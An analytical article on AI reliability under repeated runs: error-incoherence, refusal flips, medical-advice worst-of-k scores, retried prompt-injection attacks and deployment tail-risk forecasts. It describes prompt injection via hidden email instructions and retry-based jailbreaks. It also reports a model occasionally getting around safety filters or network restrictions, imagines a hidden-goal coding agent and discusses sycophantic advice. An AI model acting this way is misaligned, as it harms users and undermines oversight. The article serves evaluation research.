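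The agents did break fewer rules. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the airline conversations for violations such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Claude 3 Haiku had no violations in 36% of its conversations, and GPT-5.5 had none in 94%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model. A violation in 6% of conversations is still a high rate for an airline that handles thousands of requests a day, although most of the violations were of low or medium severity.

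### Longer tasks and occasional success

Most airline requests take a person a few minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on much longer tasks. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks.

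Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks, so METR's 80% horizons are more relevant to reliability. They are necessarily shorter than the 50% horizons. AIGazine reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, and a shorter one at 80%. The gap can be large. If a model's odds of success halved each time the task length doubled, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. If success fell more gradually with length, both would be even shorter.

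A time horizon does not distinguish intermittent failures from systematic ones. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks might always complete the same half and fail the rest, or it might have an even chance of completing each one.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure what share of a model's errors is of the intermittent kind. They are interested in a question about the long-term risks of AI, which is whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They divide a model's error into *bias*, the part that stays the same from sample to sample, and *variance*, the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

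$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

The score for a set of questions is the total variance across the questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The measure is easiest to understand for answers that either pass or fail. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let $s$ be the model's success rate on one prompt, so that $s = 1 - p$. The target is always 1 and the average result is $s$, which makes the bias $1 - s$. The variance of a pass/fail result is $s(1-s)$. With squared error, the total is

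$$(1-s)^2 + s(1-s) = 1 - s$$

which is just the failure rate. Dividing the variance by it gives

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{1-s} = s$$

For a single pass/fail prompt, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes the warfarin question 95% of the time has an incoherence of 0.95 on it, compared with 0.05 for a model that passes 5% of the time.

Over many prompts, the measure equals the chance that a retry would succeed after a failure. If we pick a failed answer at random from everything the model has produced, the chance that it came from a given prompt is proportional to that prompt's failure rate, $1-s$. A new sample from the same prompt succeeds with probability $s$. Averaging $s$ over the prompts with these weights gives the same fraction as before, the total of $s(1-s)$ divided by the total of $1-s$. Of the two imaginary models that averaged 90%, the one with the same success rate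 on every task has an incoherence of 0.9, and the one that always fails the same tasks has an incoherence of 0.

A better model can therefore have higher error-incoherence but fewer intermittent failures. Suppose a model passes each of 100 prompts half the time, and its successor passes each one 95% of the time. Incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while the number of failures in one run through the prompts, all of them intermittent, drops from about 50 to about 5.

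In the Princeton figures, for example, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84, which corresponds to an average variance of 0.04 per question. Dividing this variance by their failure rates, 87.1% and 20.8%, gives an error-incoherence of about 5% for Haiku and 19% for Gemini. Both percentages would be somewhat higher with a correction for the small number of runs. Run-to-run variation accounts for a larger share of Gemini's errors because Gemini makes far fewer of them.

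This makes "incoherence" a misleading word if taken to mean erratic behaviour in general. Hägele and colleagues state explicitly that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence, and they chose the ratio to study what errors are like separately from how common they are. That is reasonable for their question, but a safety case also depends on the number of dangerous answers, which the ratio leaves out.

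Their main results use a different version of the measure, for multiple-choice questions. Instead of counting passes, they work with the probability that a model assigns to each option, and compare these probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. If $f$ is the distribution from one sample and $\bar f$ is a type of average over samples, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, then

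$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(\text{correct})\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\log \bar f(\text{correct})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

If a model assigns the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 90% in one run and 10% in the next, the error is 1.20, of which 0.51 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore about 0.42. A model that assigns 50% both times is uncertain but doesn't vary, so its incoherence is zero.

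In this version, incoherence does not always equal the success rate, because with more than two options it also depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question with four options. Its incoherence, measured with squared error over the options, is 0.4 if it always makes the same mistake and 0.6 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns in the KL, squared-error and right-or-wrong versions of their analysis.

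### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are well behind today's best models. They took at least 30 samples for nearly every question. The tests included GPQA, which has difficult science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software bugs and automatic tests check the fixes; and questions about risky AI behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so some of the variation on those two tests comes from the prompt rather than from repeated sampling.

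For every model and every type of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the model reasoned about for longer on average. This relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, even though the larger ones made fewer errors. On one of the questions about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, because models reason for longer about harder questions. The pattern may therefore be due to difficulty alone, so they also compared samples for the same question. For each GPQA question, they divided a model's samples into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. They did the same for SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence on both tests, although average accuracy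 in the two halves was about the same.

This result is the most useful in the paper for worst-of-k, because it also avoids the problem that incoherence rises with accuracy. The SWE-bench score treats each automatic test as a pass/fail item. If two sets of runs pass the same share of tests on average but one has higher incoherence, that set must have more tests that the agent passes on some runs and fails on others. So the long runs were less repeatable than the short ones, not just more or less accurate.

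The extra length may not have caused the inconsistency. A model may write more because it made an early mistake or kept switching between two answers, in which case length is a symptom. Another experiment in the paper gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes. Incoherence rose much more in the runs that happened to be long than it fell with a larger budget.

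A developer could still treat a run that is unusually long for its question as a warning sign, whatever the reason for its length. Software can measure length without knowing the right answer or relying on the model's stated confidence. The study did not test such an alarm, and since long runs were about as accurate as short ones, it would detect unrepeatable answers better than wrong ones.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

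Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. They grouped the questions by difficulty, using the length of the largest model's reasoning as a proxy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. Results on GPQA were similar overall.

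The rise in incoherence on hard questions is less worrying than it sounds, because a model's incoherence can rise when the model gets better. If a small model gets a question right 10% of the time and a large one 50% of the time, incoherence goes from 0.1 to 0.5 on the pass/fail version of the measure. A user would prefer the large model, but would also have more reason to ask it twice.

The fall in incoherence on easy questions is harder to explain this way, because better accuracy on a single prompt would raise that prompt's incoherence. The most likely reason is that larger models stop making occasional mistakes on most easy questions, and their remaining errors are concentrated in a few questions that they get wrong every time. Some of those may have faulty answer keys, like the ones in τ-bench. Repeated runs on these questions would add little to a single test.

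The researchers also trained small models on an artificial task without language. Each model learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their systematic error (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistency (variance), so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error. This is the paper's clearest demonstration that size can make errors less consistent, but the task is very different from a chatbot answering a medical question.

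### Inconsistent answers and stable goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they are more likely to do so in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing an unintended goal. In a post summarising their paper, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The measurements do not support so broad a conclusion, because variance can have different causes. The assistant that fails to warn a warfarin patient on one run in twenty may not know about the interaction and be guessing. It may know, but lose track of the patient's other medicine during a long chain of reasoning. Or it may sometimes give more weight to pleasing a patient who plainly wants ibuprofen. Only the second of these is much like an industrial accident, but all three produce the same success rate and the same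 error-incoherence. They also need different fixes, which are better medical training for the first, a check on the final answer for the second, and a change in what the developer rewards for the third.

A stable goal can also produce intermittent failures. Suppose a coding agent has an unwanted aim and acts on it only when it seems safe, which happens in one run out of fifty. Its error-incoherence on the pass/fail measure would be 0.98, so almost all of its error would count as variance, even though every failure served the same aim. The paper gives no evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 or the other models behave like this, but the measure would not reveal it if they did.

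The researchers acknowledge much of this. Bias is defined only relative to a correct answer, so they chose tests with clear targets and left hidden goals to future work. For the open-ended questions about risky behaviour, they could use numerical representations of the text to measure how much the answers differed from each other, but they could not measure how far the answers were from what a developer would want.

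They also separate bias caused by a model's failure to pursue the goal it was trained on from bias caused by a mistake in the goal itself. They believe the second was negligible in their tests, but they expect it to account for most of the error as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, since a more capable model will pursue the mistaken goal more accurately. An assistant that learned to tell patients what they want to hear would then recommend ibuprofen nearly every time, so twenty runs of the warfarin question would show little variation.

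## Refusals, medical advice and resistance to attack under repeated runs

Developers train models to refuse requests for things like instructions for a crime. If a model gives out the instructions on one run in ten, someone who wants them can keep asking and only needs to succeed once. This makes the model harder to defend than one that gets a mathematics problem wrong equally often, which may still be useful. Broadwater points out that the usual benchmarks put each request to the model only one to three times, so they will often miss a refusal that fails occasionally.

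### Refusals over a hundred runs

Broadwater's alternative, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, adapts a method from electronics, where engineers heat, shake and overload components so that weak ones fail within a reasonable time. The tester gives a language model each prompt many times and can add stress by raising the sampling temperature.

Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and policies, choosing five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, weapons and privacy. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same temperature. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. With three runs, the models' average scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 runs, every model failed some of the time and had a perfect record on fewer prompts than with three.

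Gemma 3N, a small model from Google, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, looked almost equally safe in the imitation benchmark, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989. Over 100 runs, the gap between them was wider, but its size depends on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.3 |
| Harmful answers and non-refusals | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.4 |
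| Harmful answers, non-refusals and gibberish | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.5 |

The ratio jumps to 11.4 because of the judge's instructions. If a request has a harmful purpose, the judge counts an answer as safe only if it explicitly refuses. An answer that changes the subject or discusses the topic in a general, academic way counts as a "non-refusal", even if it contains no direct instructions. About 14% of Gemma's answers fell into this group, compared with less than 0.5% of GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS also produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, which Gemma never did. A safety case about weapons instructions should probably use the figures for harmful answers, while a company choosing a customer service assistant would also care about the gibberish.

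Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference to three of the models, but GPT-OSS's overall failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3%. Broadwater does not explain why, but the likely reason is that GPT-OSS produced less gibberish. Harmful answers and non-refusals together made up only 1.7% of its output at temperature zero, so they cannot account for most of the 5-point fall. Always picking the most probable token can make a model repeat the same text over and over, and random sampling makes this less likely. The fall is therefore not good evidence that a higher temperature makes refusals more reliable.

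These percentages are also a poor guide to today's leading models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models are small. A single automated judge labelled more than 72,000 answers, and Broadwater checked 100 of its labels by hand.

Broadwater's comparison between three runs and 100 is also weak evidence that a few runs hide failures, because the number of runs doesn't change the expected failure rate, only how precisely a tester can estimate it. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for a non-refusal and 0 for a harmful or garbled one. By that scoring, Gemma's 100 runs would average 0.88 and GPT-OSS's 0.92, well below the 0.978 and 0.989 from three runs. Something else must explain most of the gap, probably a difference in how Broadwater scored the two tests.

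A companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), supports this reading. There, the four models failed on an average of 14.4% of answers with only three runs per prompt, and one of them failed on 31.9%. So three runs were enough to show that something was wrong. The failures were also concentrated. In 81.7% of the pairings of a prompt with a model, all three answers were safe, which means that the other 18.3% produced every failure and averaged about 2.4 failures in three runs. Most failures at temperature zero were therefore systematic or close to it, and a single run would usually have found them. (The companion paper puts the number of prompts at about 225, not 90, so the two papers may not describe exactly the same test.)

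More runs are still useful because they reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, and refusal tests are cheap to repeat. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts costs $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with 50. Estimated failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 runs.

### Refusals that flip from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examines how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same request repeatedly. A revised version from October 2026 covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. The five runs at each temperature used different *seeds*, the numbers that start the software's random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial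 help or full compliance.

The label changed at least once on 18% of requests for Gemma 3 12B, the steadiest model, and on 26% to 28% for the other three. Changes were more common at higher temperatures. Among the five runs at temperature zero, the label changed on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Many of these flips are less alarming than they sound because they were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests that flipped dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models were also least consistent on subjects where it was least clear that an answer would do any harm. Larsen called a request unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 80% of the runs. Of the requests involving copyright, such as those for a passage from a protected book, 89% were unstable, compared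 with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Some flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text on all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. At that rate, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips across all 876 requests, and Larsen counted only 81 for this model at temperature zero. This extrapolation is rough, since requests with identical answers may be unusually easy or hard to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such requests, so the problem varied by model. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

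In 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model (13%), the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. These are the important cases if a user is prepared to ask again. About 400 of them were intermittent failures, meaning that the same model refused or gave only partial help on other runs. Broadwater's results from three runs were quite different, but that test used temperature zero and also counted evasive answers as failures. Larsen estimates that half of the 454 pairings would produce a harmful answer within about two tries, and 69% within five. Many of the 454 probably involve copyright, because the models complied with 46% of copyright requests.

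Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label in three runs matched the most common label across all 20 runs about 95% of the time, while a single run matched it 92.5% of the time. But the most common label is the wrong thing to measure in a safety test. If a model gives a harmful answer in 3 runs out of 20, its most common label is still a refusal, so the request counts as safe. Three runs would include no harmful answer about 60% of the time.

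### Medical advice

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives worst-of-k scores for medical advice. Its Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) has 2,069 questions in Chinese, which 32 specialist doctors helped write. The repeatability test used 60 cases, two for each of the benchmark's 30 criteria, such as missed emergencies, lethal drug interactions and wrong doses. Six models answered each case ten times at temperature 1, and each answer received a grade from 0 to 1.

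Every model's score fell substantially as k increased. DeepSeek-R1 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 for k from 1 to 3, and about 0.4 at k = 10. OpenAI's o3 had fallen to about 0.4 by k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores by k = 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 at k = 10, so on nearly every case at least one of its ten answers got a grade close to zero. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored highest at every k and lost about a third of its score.

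Wang, the first author, works for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT. MedGPT beat the second-best model by 15.3% on the full benchmark, but its lead nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues ran the leading models on part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by OpenAI rather than Medlinker. MedGPT scored 0.902 there and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.893. Such high scores leave less room for a lead, but it would still be unwise to rely on MedGPT's advantage in the repeatability test until an independent group reproduces it.

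The drops in the other models' scores are more informative, but grading errors probably caused some of them. DeepSeek-R1 was both the grader and one of the models under test. Wang and colleagues checked for bias by substituting three other graders. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but scores from different graders differed by 0.23 to 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call this difference small. It may be small enough for ranking models by their averages, but worst-of-k is more sensitive to grading errors. On pass/fail questions, wrongly failing 4% of good answers would cut a perfect model's score by a third at k = 10, about as much as MedGPT lost.

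Grading errors are unlikely to explain all of the decline in worst-of-k scores. At a temperature of 0.2, most models had higher scores than at a temperature of 1, and their scores fell less as k increased. Changing how the models sample should not make the grader more accurate, so at least part of the decline must have come from the models' answers. This comparison may not apply to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, because reasoning models often reject or ignore the temperature setting.

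The models in this test date from the first half of 2025. The test has only two cases per criterion, too few to tell whether dosing advice, for example, is more or less stable than diagnosis. The emergency cases from Liu and colleagues are probably better evidence on diagnosis because physicians graded every answer, although each model had only three runs.

Other medical studies have measured how well a model's answers agree with each other rather than how bad the worst one is. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models distinguishes *repeatability*, which is agreement between answers under identical conditions, from *reproducibility*, which is agreement when the conditions differ in a planned way, such as having another user ask. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 in Patient-Facing Information* on chest wall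 deformities tested something somewhere between the two by asking the same questions on two consecutive days from newly created accounts. ChatGPT-4o's two sets of answers agreed almost perfectly, and the other two models' agreed slightly less. But two answers per question would miss most rare failures, and a model that gives the same wrong advice twice still scores perfectly on agreement. Most of the errors in that study concerned treatment and follow-up, where consistent mistakes could do real harm.

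Current models make far fewer dangerous mistakes on average. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (Cortico Health Technologies, October 2026) reported results for 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. Each model read a summary of a patient's symptoms and history and decided whether to warn the doctor about a dangerous condition. The top five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, missed between 1.9% and 2.5% of the serious cases, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 49%. The top five also raised unnecessary warnings for more than a quarter of the patients who needed only routine care. Their scores may be slightly inflated, since Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the scoring rules and two other highly ranked models wrote the reference answers used to check them.

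The headline scores come from one answer per patient, so some of the results are hard to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol missed about 13 serious cases, 11 of them among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. The model may always miss those 11 patients, perhaps because their symptoms are vague, and always catch the other 14. Or it may have roughly a 44% chance of missing any of the 25. In that case, a doctor who asked twice and acted on either warning would catch about 81% of the cancers instead of 56%. Running the same 25 cases five more times would be enough to distinguish these possibilities.

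### Attackers who can try again

Unlike a patient, who gets whichever answer the model happens to produce, an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email to an airline's AI agent might contain a hidden line telling the agent to refund a non-refundable ticket. If the agent ignores it, the attacker can send another email. The risk is then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a success.

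The security firm Gray Swan tests models this way. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the source of the passage in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the success rate would be if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success in every test scenario.

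| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success within that number | If all attempts were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Retrying clearly helps the attacker. For the two newest Claude models in the table, the success rate within 15 attempts is 10 or 11 times the rate for a single attempt. Someone who saw only the single-attempt rate of 0.2% for Opus 5 would underestimate the danger from a persistent attacker by a factor of ten. Opus 5 still resisted attacks much better than its competitors. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

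All the measured rates are lower than the last column predicts, which suggests that success is concentrated in some scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.5 are the most informative because they cover three different numbers of attempts. They would fit almost exactly if 37% of the scenarios were immune to the attacks and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Real scenarios are unlikely to divide into two such groups, and another pattern could fit the same three numbers. If the 37% are immune, going beyond 100 attempts would gain the attacker almost nothing, but if they are merely difficult, the success rate would keep rising.

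When successful attacks are concentrated in certain scenarios, a developer can look for what those scenarios have in common and fix it. An attacker who finds a scenario that often works can also use it against every company that runs the same model in a similar way.

The meaning of these numbers depends on how the tester draws the attempts. If each attempt repeats the same attack, the result measures variation between samples, like the other worst-of-k scores. If the attacker changes the wording or technique each time, the result also measures how sensitive the model is to the attack's content. The second measure is more realistic, because a real attacker would not keep repeating something that had failed. But it can't show how much of the risk would remain if the model always gave the same answer to the same input.

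Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension against an attacker that changed its approach, combined several known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported the percentage of all attacks that succeeded, which is an average and does not measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. A 1% success rate could mean that the attacker succeeded on every attempt in one out of every 100 environments and never in the others, or that it succeeded once in every environment.

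This ambiguity doesn't arise for Claude Opus 5, because attacks on its browser agent succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios tested, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, those scenarios may not include the kind that would have worked. If 1% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random selection of 129 would contain none of them about 27% of the time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for two later models, reports that resistance to this type of attack has improved again.

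### What developers report about repeated refusals

Developers sometimes run refusal tests repeatedly and publish only the average. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported that it refused 90.3% of the time. This means the model failed to refuse in 59 of 610 answers.

Those 59 failures could have come from as few as six requests. The model would then have carried out those six nearly every time and refused the other 55 on all ten runs, for a worst-of-10 score of 90%. The failures could also have come from 59 different requests, once each, for a score of 3%. If the model were equally likely to refuse every request, the score would be about 36%. In the first case, Anthropic could study the six requests and train the model to refuse them. In the second, almost anyone with a malicious request could get help by asking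 about ten times, unless Anthropic noticed the repeated attempts and blocked the account.

Anthropic could work out the true figure without further testing, since it already has the ten results for each request. For prompt injection, by contrast, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results for one attempt and for 15. A person with a malicious coding request can retry just as easily as someone sending hidden instructions.

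Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5's outputs inside the company and found that, to finish a user's task, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Most of the monitored outputs presumably came from ordinary work in which no restriction stood in the way. The rate could be far higher on tasks where a restriction blocks the easiest solution, so a company that mainly gives the model such tasks could see the behaviour much more often than once in 10,000 outputs.

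## From a failure rate per answer to failures in a whole deployment

The number of failures in a deployment depends on its *exposure*, the number of answers or actions the system produces over a stated period. If a system handles $n$ requests, request $i$ has failure probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, then

$$\text{expected failures} = n\,\bar p \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

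A service with a million requests a day and an average $p$ of 1 in 100,000 would average ten failures a day. The chance of at least one failure on any day is 99.995%, so a day without failures would occur about once every 60 years.

The two formulas are easier to confuse when the numbers are smaller. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The average is one harmful output a day, but a footnote also gives the chance of at least one as approximately 1. That chance is 63%, because some days have two or more harmful outputs and others have none.

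Only the second formula requires failures to be independent. If the only failures were 300 on one day each month, caused by a faulty update, the average would still be ten a day, but most days would have none. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the chance that a model completes its next $n$ tasks without a failure. It leaves out agents and long conversations because their failures may not be independent. For example, an agent that misreads a booking in its second step may get every later step wrong.

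OpenAI published failure rates from real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which applied an automated grader to a sample of ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help involving self-harm 3.7 times and presented something as true 322 times although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. At a million turns a day, those rates would produce 37 incidents of the first kind and about 3,200 of the second each day.

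### Two ways to reach the same average

An average $p$ of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries that risk. It could also mean that one prompt in 1,000 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail.

| | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 in 100,000 on every prompt | 1% on one prompt in 1,000, zero on the rest |
| Expected failures in a million requests | 10 | 10 |
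| Chance of a failure if someone repeats the worst prompt 100 times | 0.1% | 63% |
| Worst-of-100 score | 99.90% | 99.94% |

The daily count is the same, but the second system is much easier to abuse. Someone who finds one of its bad prompts and repeats it 100 times will probably get a failure. Yet the second system's worst-of-100 score is slightly better.

Worst-of-k takes the worst sample for each prompt and then averages over prompts. It does not measure the worst prompt that users might send, and extra runs can't reveal a bad prompt that is missing from the test. If one prompt in 1,000 is bad, a random test of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including no bad prompts, in which case it will show no failures.

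A tester who can sample 100,000 answers from the second system therefore has to choose between testing more prompts and running each prompt more times. Running 100,000 prompts once each has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with 47% for running 1,000 prompts 100 times each. However, running each prompt 100 times can show whether it fails repeatedly.

Real failures can be very concentrated. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, a certain fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B often got the multiplication wrong when that fraction was 2/7, and these versions accounted for about 82% of its failures on the problem. A single value also accounted for 86% of another model's failures on a second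 problem, and 81% of a third model's on another. These are among the most striking cases. Kim and colleagues also counted a failure only when a majority vote over many answers was wrong. Voting removes most intermittent failures, so failures in single answers would be less concentrated.

To measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by random testing, with a standard error of 1 in a million, a tester needs about ten million answers. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156 by learning which inputs tended to fail, testing those more often, and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

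A small change of wording can turn a safe prompt into one that often gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests and had a model reword each of them 25 times, without trying to trick the tested models. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. With the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the chance was 19%. A user who rephrases a refused request is therefore drawing a new prompt from the population, which may be far more dangerous than sampling the old prompt again.

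Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates as low as one in a million without drawing a million samples. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, then weighted every answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems usually don't have.

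### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test how bad the worst of the later prompts will be. Their method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sample from it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries every time in a small test even though their elicitation probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. That difference helps predict how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried yet.

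The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability of every test query. The direct way is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones, but this takes a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This is quick but understates the risk, because a model can word the same information in many other ways.

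Next, they convert each probability $p$ to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. The score can be any number, positive or negative, so extending a trend in the scores never gives a probability above 1.

They then take the ten highest scores and match each one with the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is 1/1,000 for the top query, 2/1,000 for the second and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

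$$\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$$

Finally, to forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the score at which the share is $1/n$ and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), the highest is 1 in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$), and the line passes through both. Because the line is straight in the scores, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 0.75. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 should have $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

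The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. It shows that the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which produces a straight line in the upper tail. They chose it partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so experiments are needed to check whether it applies.

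They use the line to forecast three quantities. The last column continues the example, for a deployment of 100,000 queries.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries | 2% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold | 1 in 26,000, for a threshold of 1% |
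| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one of $n$ queries shows the behaviour when the model answers each of them once | About 50% |

The second exposure formula calculates aggregate risk. The 50% figure assumes that the line also describes the many queries with low scores. Aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk because many small probabilities add up, and Jones and colleagues found the same in their data. An attacker who repeated the worst query would have a 2% chance of success per attempt, but blocking that query would hardly change the aggregate risk.

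### How accurate the forecasts were

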